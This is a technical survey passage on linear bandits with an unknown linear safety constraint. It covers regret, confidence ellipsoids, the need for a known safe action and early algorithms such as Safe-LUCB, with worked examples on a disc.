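# Linear bandits in which every action must satisfy an unknown linear safety constraint

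## What must the learner do, and how is it judged?

In each round of a bandit problem, a learner, usually a computer program, picks one action and gets a noisy reward for it, but doesn't see what rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to put money into the worse machines too to find out which one pays best. Herbert Robbins introduced the standard version of the problem in 1952.

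When there are thousands of actions, or infinitely many, a learner cannot try them one by one. Linear bandits therefore make the strong assumption that each action's average reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known numbers, called its features. The learner does not know the weights, but they are the same for all actions, so playing one action gives information about every action with similar features.

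In a safe linear bandit, each action also has an average cost, which is a second weighted sum with its own unknown weights. This average cost must stay within a limit in every round. The learner has to find out which actions meet the limit without choosing any that exceed it, while still earning a high reward.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of a company that sends notifications to the users of its app. The features might describe the number, timing and topic of each day's messages. The reward is engagement with the app, and the cost is the chance that a user gets tired of the messages and opts out. Suppose the company will tolerate an opt-out rate of 2 per cent. It wants the most engaging policy within that limit, and it would rather not exceed the limit while learning, because many users who opt out will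 not come back. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, were motivated by power grids, where an operator manages electricity demand without knowing exactly how customers will respond and must keep the grid within its operating limits throughout the experiment.

### The rule and the score

In round $t$ the learner picks an action $x_t$ from a known set of vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and then sees two numbers, a reward and a cost:

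$$r_t = \langle x_t, \theta^* \rangle + \text{noise}, \qquad c_t = \langle x_t, \mu^* \rangle + \text{noise}.$$

The reward vector $\theta^*$ and the cost vector $\mu^*$ are fixed and unknown to the learner, but the learner knows the threshold $\tau$. An action $x$ is safe if its mean cost, the inner product (weighted sum) $\langle x, \mu^* \rangle$, is at most $\tau$.

Published versions of the problem differ in their constraints, feedback and available actions. Amani and colleagues (2019) use one unknown vector to determine both the reward and the constraint, and their learner never measures the constrained quantity. The model above is the one in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019), which has a separate vector for the constraint and gives the learner a noisy measurement of the constrained quantity after each play. Pacchiano and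 colleagues also let the set of available actions change between rounds, for example when each round brings a new user. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) allows several constraints at once.

The safety requirement is a statement about the whole run:

$$\Pr\big(\langle x_t, \mu^* \rangle \le \tau \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \delta .$$

The user picks the failure probability $\delta$, say 0.01. Because "for every" is inside the probability, an entire run must be free of unsafe actions with probability at least 99 per cent. If the 99 per cent applied to each action separately, a run of 10,000 rounds could contain about 100 unsafe actions on average.

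The rule applies to mean costs, so a single user who opts out does not break it. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) studies the stricter requirement that the realised cost stay under the limit. Because the rule applies from the first round, before the learner has any data, the learner starts with one action $x_0$ that it knows to be safe, with mean cost $c_0$ strictly below $\tau$.

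The constraint applies in every round, so even after a thousand safe rounds the learner may not exceed the limit in the next one. A budget on the total cost would instead let the learner play cautiously for a while, "bank" the unused cost, as Gangrade and Saligrama put it, and use it later on actions with high reward and high cost.

Safety is a condition that the learner must meet, and its score is the regret. Write $x^*$ for the best safe action, the one with the highest mean reward among all actions with mean cost at most $\tau$. Then

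$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle x^* - x_t, \theta^* \rangle .$$

Regret compares the learner with the best *safe* action, so the learner is not penalized for missing reward that only unsafe actions offer. The formula uses mean rewards to exclude luck in the observed rewards, and some papers therefore call the result pseudo-regret. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. At a minimum, regret divided by $T$ should go to zero. Algorithms for this problem are compared by how fast that happens and how the rate depends on $d$ and on the known safe action.

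Gangrade and Saligrama's definition of regret counts only the rounds in which the learner's action has a lower reward than $x^*$. If rounds with a higher reward also counted, a learner could offset poor rounds with unsafe ones, since an unsafe action can have a higher reward than $x^*$. The restriction makes no difference for a learner that plays only safe actions, because no safe action has a higher reward than $x^*$.

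### An example in the disc

A small example makes the later algorithms easier to compare. The actions are all the points of the plane within distance 1 of the origin, and

$$\theta^* = (1, 0), \qquad \mu^* = (0.8, 0.6), \qquad \tau = 0.4, \qquad x_0 = (0, 0).$$

The reward of an action is its first coordinate. The action $x_0$, which represents doing nothing, has zero reward and zero cost. Without the safety constraint, the best action would be $(1, 0)$, with reward 1, but its cost is 0.8, twice the threshold.

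To find the best safe action, split each action into a part along $\mu^*$ and a part at right angles to it: $x = a\,\mu^* + b\,n$ with $n = (0.6, -0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, so the cost of $x$ is exactly $a$, and its reward is $0.8a + 0.6b$. For a given $a$ the disc leaves room for $b$ up to $\sqrt{1 - a^2}$, and more $b$ is always better. That leaves one number to choose, with reward

$$f(a) = 0.8\,a + 0.6\sqrt{1 - a^2}.$$

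This function rises until $a = 0.8$, which is the forbidden action $(1, 0)$. The limit stops $a$ at 0.4, so the best safe choice is $a = 0.4$ and $b = \sqrt{0.84} \approx 0.917$. In the original coordinates

$$x^* \approx (0.870, -0.493), \qquad \text{reward} \approx 0.870, \qquad \text{cost} = 0.4 .$$

So the best safe action lies exactly on the limit. The same is true for any convex set of actions in which the limit rules out every action that would be best without it. If the best safe action were strictly below the limit, a small step from it towards an unconstrained optimum would raise the reward and still be safe, so it would not be the best. Because the learner is aiming for an action on the limit, a small error in its estimate of $\mu^*$ can lead it to choose an unsafe one.

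The second coordinate of $x^*$ is negative, which earns no reward but lowers the cost, allowing a larger first coordinate. A learner that knew $\theta^*$ might instead take the most rewarding direction and shorten the action until it was safe. It would then play $(0.5, 0)$, with cost 0.4 and reward 0.5, and give up 0.370 per round compared with $x^*$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a loss of about 3,700, compared with about 8,700 for playing $x_0$ throughout. A learner therefore has to learn how the second coordinate affects cost, even though it has no effect on reward.

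### Estimating the two vectors

After each play the learner has one more noisy measurement of each vector. Nearly all the algorithms for this problem turn those measurements into estimates by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty $\lambda > 0$ on long vectors. Its solution is

$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} r_s x_s, \qquad \hat\mu_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} c_s x_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top .$$

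The regularised Gram matrix $V_t$ records which directions the learner has tried, how often, and how long the action vectors were. Both estimates use this matrix because each play yields both a reward and a cost. The term $\lambda I$ makes $V_t$ invertible even before the learner has tried every direction.

An estimate is no use for safety without an error bar, and the error bar is harder to get than in a textbook regression. There the experimenter fixes the design beforehand. Here the learner chooses each action in the light of earlier noise, so the measurements are not independent, and several early papers on linear bandits contained mistakes because their authors had overlooked this. The solution that later work adopted dates from 2011, when Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved the following. Suppose that $\theta^*$ has length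 at most $S$ and every action has length at most $L$. Suppose also that the noise averages zero given everything that came before, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta_t - \theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t \ \text{ for all } t \text{ at once}, \qquad \beta_t = R \sqrt{d \log\frac{1 + (t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S .$$

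Here $\|v\|_{V}$ means $\sqrt{v^\top V v}$, a length that weights some directions more heavily than others. The vectors within distance $\beta_t$ of the estimate form an ellipsoid that is narrower in the directions the learner has tried more. The learner builds a second ellipsoid around $\hat\mu_t$ for the cost vector. If each ellipsoid fails to contain its true vector with probability at most $\delta/2$, then both contain their true vectors with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

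For a single action $x$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the ellipsoid into an ordinary error bar:

$$|\langle x, \hat\theta_t - \theta^* \rangle| \le \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

The right-hand side is the confidence width of $x$. It bounds the error of each estimate, reward and cost, for every action simultaneously.

The two terms of $\beta_t$ cover two sources of error. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards zero, which accounts for $\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$. The other term comes from the noise, through the sum $\sum_s \eta_s x_s$, where $\eta_s$ is the noise in round $s$. This sum is a martingale: given the past, its next step averages zero, however the learner chose the action. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measure it in the norm weighted by $V_t^{-1}$, which adjusts as data accumulates. By considering the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one, they show that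 the probability of any failure is at most $\delta$. Earlier proofs bounded the failure probability in each round and added up the results, which introduced an extra logarithmic factor. A bound that holds for all $t$ at once is also useful for safe bandits, because the safety requirement covers every round. If the cost ellipsoid contains the true cost parameter in every round, a learner that only plays actions whose estimated cost plus confidence width stays below $\tau$ is always safe.

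The width depends strongly on direction, as an example on the disc shows. Let the noise have $R = 0.1$, and take $\lambda = S = L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ for each ellipsoid. Before the first play, every action of length 1 has width 1.30, which is useless for a quantity that lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the learner then plays $(0.4, 0)$, a safe action with cost 0.32, a thousand times. The width of $(1, 0)$ falls to 0.12, but the width of $(0, 1)$ rises to 1.48, because $\beta_t$ grows slowly with time and the plays gave no information about the second coordinate. The best safe action, $(0.870, -0.493)$, depends on both coordinates, and its width is still 0.74, so the learner cannot certify that the action is safe.

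### How fast the error bars shrink

An error bar can stay wide forever if the learner avoids the corresponding direction. But playing an action with a wide error bar narrows it, so the learner cannot keep playing such actions indefinitely. The elliptical potential lemma makes this precise, and almost every regret bound for linear bandits, with or without safety constraints, uses it.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a short proof. Playing $x_t$ changes the determinant of the Gram matrix by a simple factor:

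$$\det V_{t+1} = \det V_t \cdot \big(1 + \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}\big).$$

A play with a large width therefore makes the determinant jump. But the determinant has a ceiling. Each play adds at most $L^2$ to the sum of the eigenvalues of $V_t$, and for a given sum their product is largest when all $d$ of them are equal, so after $T$ plays it is at most $(\lambda + TL^2/d)^d$. Only so many large jumps fit under that ceiling. Taking logarithms, and using $u \le 2\log(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, gives the version that Gangrade and Saligrama state for actions of length at most 1 and $\lambda = 1$:

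$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}} \le 2d \log(1 + T/d), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \sqrt{2dT \log(1 + T/d)} .$$

Up to the logarithm, the widths (before multiplication by $\beta_t$) add up to at most about $\sqrt{dT}$. In the disc with $T = 10{,}000$, the bound on the sum is about 584, or 0.058 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, which makes the lemma especially useful for safe bandits, where caution distorts the learner's choices.

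The idea predates bandit theory in its present form, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace it to work by Lai, Robbins and Wei around 1980. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) gives a new proof using linear algebra. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) gives a sequence of one-dimensional actions for which the bound is tight, including the logarithm. Proofs that use the lemma therefore cannot avoid all logarithmic factors, though this does not by itself rule out better algorithms. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) generalises the lemma to any positive definite starting matrix, whereas the standard version requires one at least as large as the identity.

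### Regret without a safety limit

With these tools the regret of an ordinary linear bandit takes only a few lines, and that regret is the benchmark for the safe problem. The algorithm is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". In each round it computes for every action the highest reward that the data still allow, and plays the action for which this figure is largest:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x \ \langle x, \hat\theta_t \rangle + \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

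This is the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. Let $x^*$ for the moment be the best action of all, since there is no limit to respect. As long as the ellipsoid holds,

$$\langle x^*, \theta^* \rangle \ \le\ \langle x^*, \hat\theta_t \rangle + \beta_t \|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}} \ \le\ \langle x_t, \hat\theta_t \rangle + \beta_t \|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} \ \le\ \langle x_t, \theta^* \rangle + 2\beta_t \|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

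The outer inequalities come from the error bars of $x^*$ and $x_t$, and the middle one holds because the learner chose $x_t$ over $x^*$. Together they show that the learner loses at most twice the confidence width of the action it played. This bound doesn't depend on the width of $x^*$, which may be enormous. An optimistic learner can therefore lose much in a round only if its error bar for the chosen action was wide, and playing that action narrows the error bar.

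Summing over the rounds with the elliptical potential lemma gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 2 \beta_T \sqrt{2dT \log(1 + T/d)} .$$

The formula has one explicit factor of $\sqrt{d}$ and another inside $\beta_T$, so the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms. For the disc without its limit, with the constants used above, the bound is about 1,780 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.18 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound per round falls to 0.023.

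No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below order $d\sqrt{T}$, so Dragazis and Pacchiano call this rate minimax optimal in both $d$ and $T$. Regret can be lower on easier instances. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that their algorithm's regret grows only like a power of $\log T$ when the best action beats every rival worth considering by a fixed gap, as happens when the actions form a polygon with a unique best corner. A disc has no such gap, because there are always actions slightly worse than the best one.

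How much of this still holds under a safety limit depends on the middle inequality, which compares $x_t$ with $x^*$ and so requires $x^*$ to be among the actions the learner could choose. It always is in the unconstrained problem, but in the disc with its limit, $x^*$ is still not available after a thousand plays of $(0.4, 0)$.

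## Why must one safe action be known in advance?

Before the first round, the learner has no measurements. It usually has a bound $S$ on the length of the cost vector, but the vector could point in any direction. For an action $x$, the worst case is a cost vector of length $S$ that points the same way as $x$, which gives a mean cost of $S\|x\|$. If that is more than $\tau$, the learner can't rule out that $x$ is unsafe. If it is more than $\tau$ for every available action, the learner can't certify any first action as safe. It also can't gather data first, because it only gets data by playing.

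Pacchiano and colleagues therefore call knowing a safe action "absolutely necessary". In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) make the same point for problems where the loss and the constraint can both be nonlinear. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) make it for reinforcement learning, where each action also changes the situation in which the learner chooses next.

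In practice the safe action is often doing nothing, or carrying on as before. A company already has a notification policy with an acceptable opt-out rate, and a hospital already has a standard treatment. Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model contains a safe action because a dose of zero has zero cost, although they describe their algorithm as needing no safe action in advance. They also work out how large the first dose may be. In their model the dose multiplies the patient's mean cost and the noise by the same known factor, between 0 and 1, and the realised cost has to stay under the threshold $\tau$. If the mean cost at full dose is at most 1, the noise has scale 0.2, $\tau = 0.4$ and the tolerated failure probability is 1 per cent, the first dose may have a factor of up to 0.25, compared with 0.4 if only the mean cost had to stay under the threshold.

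### When playing the safe action gives no information

A known safe action gives the learner something to play in the first round, but playing it may not reveal which other actions are safe. Suppose there are $K$ unrelated slot machines. In the linear model they are the coordinate vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, so each machine has its own entry in the cost vector. If only $e_1$ is known to be safe, playing it gives no information about the other machines' costs, just as playing $(0.4, 0)$ in the disc gave no information about the second coordinate. The learner has to play $e_2$ to find out whether it is safe, but isn't allowed to play it until it is known to be safe.

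Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that the problem can be solved for unrelated arms only if the learner may randomise between arms and the limit applies to the mixture's average cost. According to *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), Bernasconi and colleagues showed in 2022 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe in every round and have regret that grows more slowly than $T$, even in simple problems with a few arms.

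Sridharan and Yoo give a general version of the argument. Let $P$ be a set of safe actions, and suppose the learner knows the exact cost of each. Suppose also that for every action outside $P$, some cost function consistent with these known costs makes that action unsafe. Then a learner that must be safe can never leave $P$. If every action in $P$ earns at least $c$ less than the best safe action, the regret is at least $cT$. More data from $P$ would not help, because the learner already knows the costs there exactly.

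Shared features do not always prevent this. In another of their examples, the cost is linear, the cost vector has length at most 1, and the threshold is zero. The only action known to be safe is the origin, whose cost is zero, so it has no safety margin. Playing the origin returns only noise, and every other action might exceed the threshold, so the learner stays at the origin forever. This is why the definition of the known safe action requires $c_0$ to be strictly below $\tau$. The requirement is common well beyond linear bandits. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a paper on when a learner should abstain, observes that guarantees of zero violation generally rely on a fallback that meets the constraint with a known amount of slack.

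### Small steps away from the safe action

With a positive margin, linearity gives the learner a way out. Take any action $x$, however costly, and mix a small amount of it into $x_0$:

$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x_0 + \gamma\,x, \qquad \langle x_\gamma, \mu^*\rangle = c_0 + \gamma\,\big(\langle x, \mu^*\rangle - c_0\big).$$

The mixture is safe as long as the second term is at most the safety margin $\Gamma = \tau - c_0$. If no action can have a mean cost above 1, then $\gamma = \Gamma/(1-c_0)$ keeps the mixture safe for every $x$. In the notification example, the limit is 2 per cent and the current policy is at 1 per cent, so the first step can go about 1 per cent of the way towards an untried policy.

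The learner measures the cost at $x_\gamma$, subtracts $c_0$, and divides by $\gamma$ to estimate how much more $x$ costs than $x_0$. The division also magnifies the noise, so learning the cost of $x$ to a given accuracy takes about $1/\gamma^2$ times as many plays at $x_\gamma$ as it would at $x$ itself. But as the estimate improves, the learner can certify a longer step if the cost does not rise too much in that direction, and a longer step magnifies the noise less.

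All this assumes that the mixtures are available actions, which is true if the action set is star-convex around $x_0$, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from $x_0$ to each of its points. Every convex set that contains $x_0$ is star-convex around it, and so is a plus sign centred on $x_0$, even though it isn't convex. A collection of separate arms is not star-convex.

A counterexample in earlier work on safe reinforcement learning shows that every algorithm fails on some sets that are not star-convex, which the case of separate arms already shows. Shi and colleagues say the counterexample proves that star-convexity is necessary, but it does not rule out algorithms for other sets without the property. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a different class of sets. Its example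 is a car at an intersection that can either creep forward and let the traffic pass, or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it. Anything in between would cause a collision, so the available actions form two separate regions, and no line segment within the set joins them.

Their assumption has two parts. The first is that a small ball of actions surrounds $x_0$. Because the cost is linear, measurements from inside the ball are enough to estimate the whole cost vector, so the learner can certify an action on the far side of the gap without crossing it. The second is that, for each action close to the limit, a short piece of the segment from that action back towards $x_0$ is also available. Otherwise, the best action could be an isolated point exactly on the limit, which the learner could never certify because its confidence width never reaches zero.

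The algorithm begins with random actions at a fixed distance $\epsilon$ from $x_0$. This adds a term of order $1/(\epsilon^2\iota^2)$ to the regret bound, where $\iota$ is how far below the limit the second condition applies. Neither assumption implies the other, since the plus sign has no ball around its centre. Star-convexity is therefore sufficient for the small-step argument, but a learner can also succeed on some action sets that aren't star-convex.

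### The first safe ball

In the first round, the learner can safely play any available action within distance $\Gamma/S$ of $x_0$, where $S$ is an upper bound on the length of the cost vector. This is because moving a distance $r$ from $x_0$ raises the mean cost by at most $Sr$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the disc example, $x_0$ is the origin, $S = 1$ and $\Gamma = \tau = 0.4$, so the learner can start with any action within 0.4 of the centre. The bound is tight in this example, because the action $0.4\,\mu^*$ has a cost of exactly 0.4.

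The confidence ellipsoid gives a smaller answer. Take $\lambda = 1$, noise scale 0.1 and, for this calculation, $\delta = 0.05$. Before any data arrive, the estimate of the cost vector is zero and

$$\beta_1 = 0.1\sqrt{2\log(1/0.05)} + 1 \approx 1.245 .$$

The width of an action $x$ is then $1.245\,\|x\|$. The pessimistic set contains the actions whose estimated cost plus width is at most $\tau$, so here it is a ball of radius $0.4/1.245 \approx 0.32$.

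The norm bound contributes the 1 in $\beta_1$, and by itself it would give a radius of 0.4. The other 0.245 in $\beta_1$ is the allowance for noise, which is present at $t = 1$ even though the learner has not made a noisy measurement yet. A larger $\lambda$ would bring the first radius closer to 0.4, and with $\lambda = 100$ it is 0.39. But the estimate would then behave as if the learner had already seen 100 measurements of zero in every direction, and real data would take much longer to outweigh them.

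Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, use both guarantees. Once their algorithm has a direction to play, it computes the length that the norm bound certifies and the length that the pessimistic set certifies, and it takes the longer one. The norm bound stays useful for some time after the first round, as the disc shows. Suppose the learner repeatedly plays an action of length 0.4 in one fixed direction, and suppose for simplicity that the noise averages out to zero. The ellipsoid then certifies these lengths:

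| Plays at length 0.4 | Along the best safe action $(0.870, -0.493)$ | Along $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| True limit | 1 | 0.5 |

Along $(1, 0)$, the direction of highest reward, it takes about 250 plays for the ellipsoid to certify more than the norm bound did at the start. Longer steps speed up certification. If the learner moves to length 0.56 along the best safe action after the first 100 plays, it can certify 0.83 after 1,000 total plays, compared with 0.78 if it doesn't move.

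In ordinary linear bandits, $S$ is a technical constant that appears in the regret bound. Here, choosing $S$ also means assuming that certain actions are safe. Sridharan and Yoo make this connection explicit by assuming that a ball of actions around the origin is safe and deducing the bound on the length of the cost vector from that. If someone sets $S$ too low, the learner's first action may violate the constraint.

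### Mixing a safe arm with random ones

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, turned the idea of small steps into a complete algorithm for a problem with one unknown vector instead of two. The constraint is a floor $b$ on the mean reward of every action, rather than a limit on a separate cost. The learner starts with a baseline arm whose mean reward is at least a known number $b_0 > b$. They have clinical trials in mind, where the baseline is the best treatment known so far. They call the difference $b_0 - b$, which corresponds to the safety margin, an "exploration budget".

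To explore, the algorithm plays

$$(1-\rho)\,x^{\text{safe}} + \rho\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random point on the boundary of the action set, which is an ellipsoid. Replacing a fraction $\rho$ of the safe arm by $u$ moves the action by at most $\rho$ times the ellipsoid's longest diameter $D$. The mean reward therefore falls by at most $\rho D S$, and the mixture stays above the floor if

$$\rho \le \frac{b_0 - b}{D\,S} .$$

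The algorithm starts with $x^{\text{safe}}$ as its baseline. Once the highest lower confidence bound on any arm's reward reaches $b_0$, the arm with that bound becomes the new baseline. The algorithm then explores around a better arm and loses less reward.

In the other kind of move, the greedy one, the algorithm plays the arm that would be best if its current estimate were exactly right. It does this only if the arm's lower confidence bound is at least $b$ and the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at least a constant times $\sqrt{t}$. The second condition means that the algorithm has explored every direction enough. If either condition fails, the algorithm explores.

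The $\sqrt{t}$ in the second condition balances the losses from exploratory and greedy plays. Each exploratory play adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of information in every direction, so about $\sqrt{T}$ such plays are enough. In a greedy round, the squared estimation error is of order $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. Because the boundary of an ellipsoid is curved, the greedy arm's loss is only proportional to this squared error, and these losses add up to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The expected regret is therefore at most $C\sqrt{T}\log T$. The theorem gives no formula for $C$, so it doesn't show how the regret depends on the dimension or the budget.

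The safety guarantee applies to each round separately, with a failure probability $\delta_t$ that the user sets. If the $\delta_t$ add up to $\delta$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. A sequence that shrinks like $1/t^2$ satisfies this condition and those of the regret theorem. In the simulation, the actions formed a disc, the baseline earned 2.24 per round, the floor was 80 per cent of that, and the formula above allowed $\rho = 0.224$. All 250 runs stayed above the floor. A competing algorithm that guarantees only the cumulative reward fell below the floor early on, though its regret grew more slowly at first. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the per-round floor to networks of learners, and also uses a conservative exploratory action in rounds with too little data.

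A floor on reward is an easier constraint than a limit on a separate cost. The best arm earns at least as much as the baseline, so it is always above the floor. The constraint therefore excludes only arms that a good learner would abandon anyway. With a separate cost vector, the best safe action usually lies on the limit, as in the disc, and greedy play with occasional exploration performs poorly.

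### When the margin is unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the constraint value of $x_0$ exactly. This is reasonable if $x_0$ is a policy that a company has run for years, but less so if a regulator has only declared it safe. In that case, the learner can measure the safety margin without risk by playing $x_0$ repeatedly.

Pacchiano and colleagues do this with a simple stopping test. For noise of scale 1, the average observed cost after $t$ plays is within

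$$\epsilon_t = \sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)/t}$$

of $c_0$, with high probability for all $t$ at once. The learner stops when the estimated margin, $\tau$ minus the average cost, is at least $3\epsilon_t$. The estimate is then between half and one and a half times the true margin. That is accurate enough, because their main algorithm uses it only to set a tuning constant, and an error by a constant factor there changes the regret bound only by a constant factor. The error $\epsilon_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and has to become comparable to $\Gamma$, so the number of plays is of order $1/\Gamma^2$. More precisely, it lies between $8\log(2T/\delta)/\Gamma^2$ and $32\log(2T/\delta)/\Gamma^2$.

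The learner applies the same test to the reward of $x_0$, to estimate $1 - r_0$, its distance from the highest possible reward of 1. Each of these warm-up rounds loses at most $1 - r_0$, so the regret of the whole phase is at most

$$32\,\log(2T/\delta)\,\max\left(\frac{1-r_0}{\Gamma^2},\ \frac{1}{1-r_0}\right).$$

For a million rounds with $\delta = 0.01$, $\Gamma = 0.1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, this allows up to 61,200 warm-up rounds and a regret of 30,600. Halving the margin quadruples both. The warm-up grows only logarithmically with $T$, so for a fixed margin it eventually becomes negligible next to $\sqrt{T}$, but in a short run with a small margin it might take up every round. The term $(1-r_0)/\Gamma^2$ also appears, with a smaller constant, in the paper's lower bound for any safe algorithm.

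Gangrade and Saligrama use a similar warm-up in S-COLTS, an algorithm that chooses actions by adding random noise to its estimates. The warm-up keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on the margin, and stops when the lower bound is at least half the upper one. This is equivalent to the earlier rule that the estimated margin must be at least three times its error bar. But their error bars grow with $\log\log t$ instead of $\log T$, so the learner doesn't have to know the length of the run. In the example above, if the averages equal the true means, the S-COLTS warm-up stops after about 25,000 rounds and that of Pacchiano and colleagues after about 34,000.

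S-COLTS then uses the lower confidence bound as its estimate $\Gamma_0$ of the margin $\Gamma$, and this estimate lies between $\Gamma/2$ and $\Gamma$. With several constraints, it waits until each one passes the test and then uses the smallest lower bound. It also returns to the safe action whenever an enlarged confidence width for that action exceeds $\Gamma_0/3$, since otherwise the random noise could make even the safe action look infeasible.

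If $x_0$ lies exactly on the limit, neither test ever stops as long as the error bars hold. The learner keeps playing $x_0$ and stays safe, but its regret grows in proportion to $T$ unless $x_0$ is the best safe action.

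## Why does caution add to regret, and how did the first algorithm handle it?

A cautious learner picks only from the pessimistic set, which contains the actions whose estimated cost plus confidence width is at most $\tau$. The obvious algorithm runs UCB on this set.

The usual regret proof then fails at its middle inequality, which needs $x^*$ to be available. When $x^*$ lies exactly on the limit, it is almost never available. Its true cost is $\tau$, so its estimated cost plus width is at least $\tau$, and equals $\tau$ only if the estimate is too low by the full width.

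Amani and colleagues, who proposed the first algorithm with a regret bound for this kind of constraint, measure the damage by splitting the loss in each round. Let $\tilde\theta_t$ be the vector in the reward ellipsoid that makes the chosen action look best, so that $\langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t\rangle$ is the optimistic reward of $x_t$. Then

$$\langle x^* - x_t, \theta^*\rangle \;=\; \underbrace{\langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t - \theta^*\rangle}_{\text{estimation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\langle x^*, \theta^*\rangle - \langle x_t, \tilde\theta_t\rangle}_{\text{regret of safety}} .$$

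The estimation error is at most twice the confidence width of $x_t$, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds its sum over rounds by order $d\sqrt{T}$, as in an ordinary linear bandit. Amani and colleagues call the rest of the regret the "regret of safety". This term is never positive without a constraint, but with one it is positive whenever the true reward of $x^*$ exceeds the optimistic reward of every certified action.

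### How plain optimism gets stuck

The regret of safety doesn't always shrink as data accumulate. Take the disc example, with a noisy measurement of both reward and cost after each play, and suppose the learner has played $(0.4, 0)$ a thousand times. If the noise has averaged out, the estimated reward vector is $(0.994, 0)$ and the estimated cost vector is $(0.795, 0)$. Write $w$ for the confidence width of an action $(a, b)$. The learner now maximises $0.994a + w$ among the actions with $0.795a + w \le 0.4$. For all of these,

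$$0.994a + w \;=\; 0.199a + (0.795a + w) \;\le\; 0.199a + 0.4 .$$

So the learner chooses the largest $a$ that it can certify. Any nonzero $b$ widens the error bar and reduces that $a$, so the learner plays $(0.44, 0)$. This gives no information about the second coordinate, and the same calculation applies in the next round. The learner moves slowly towards $(0.5, 0)$ and never leaves the axis, as long as its estimated reward along the axis stays above its estimated cost. It loses at least 0.370 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

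After the thousand plays, the optimistic reward of $(0.44, 0)$ is 0.49, while the best safe action earns 0.87. The regret of safety is therefore 0.38 per round, compared with an estimation error of only 0.05. Optimism doesn't help because an untried direction adds the same width to the reward estimate and to the constraint estimate. The learner has to shorten an action in that direction to keep it safe, which lowers the optimistic reward by more than the added width raises it. Amani and colleagues address this by making the learner explore at random first, while later algorithms enlarge the bonus on the reward.

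### A cost that the learner never measures

In their 2019 model, the learner never measures the cost, which depends on the same unknown vector $\theta^*$ as the reward. The constraint is

$$\langle Bx, \theta^*\rangle \le \tau$$

for a known matrix $B$. In other words, the cost vector is $\mu^* = B^\top\theta^*$. (The original paper minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward, which only changes the sign of $B$.) Everything the learner knows about safety comes from its estimate of $\theta^*$.

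The estimated cost of $x$ is $\langle Bx, \hat\theta_t\rangle$, and its error bars have width $\beta_t\|Bx\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. Playing $x$ gives the learner information about $\theta^*$ in the direction of $x$, but the cost of $x$ depends on $\theta^*$ in the direction of $Bx$.

The disc fits this model if $B$ is the rotation

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

because then $B^\top\theta^* = (0.8, 0.6)$. The rotation takes the best safe action $(0.870, -0.493)$ to $(0.4, -0.917)$, which points about 37 degrees away from it. With $\lambda = 1$, a learner that only plays in the direction of $x^*$ can never get the width for the cost of $x^*$ below $0.6\,\beta_t$. Since $\beta_t$ is above 1, that width alone exceeds the threshold of 0.4. To certify $x^*$, the learner has to play in other directions.

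### Safe-LUCB

Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. For the first $T'$ rounds it ignores reward and plays at random in a small set that it knows to be safe:

$$\{x : \|Bx\| \le \tau/S\} .$$

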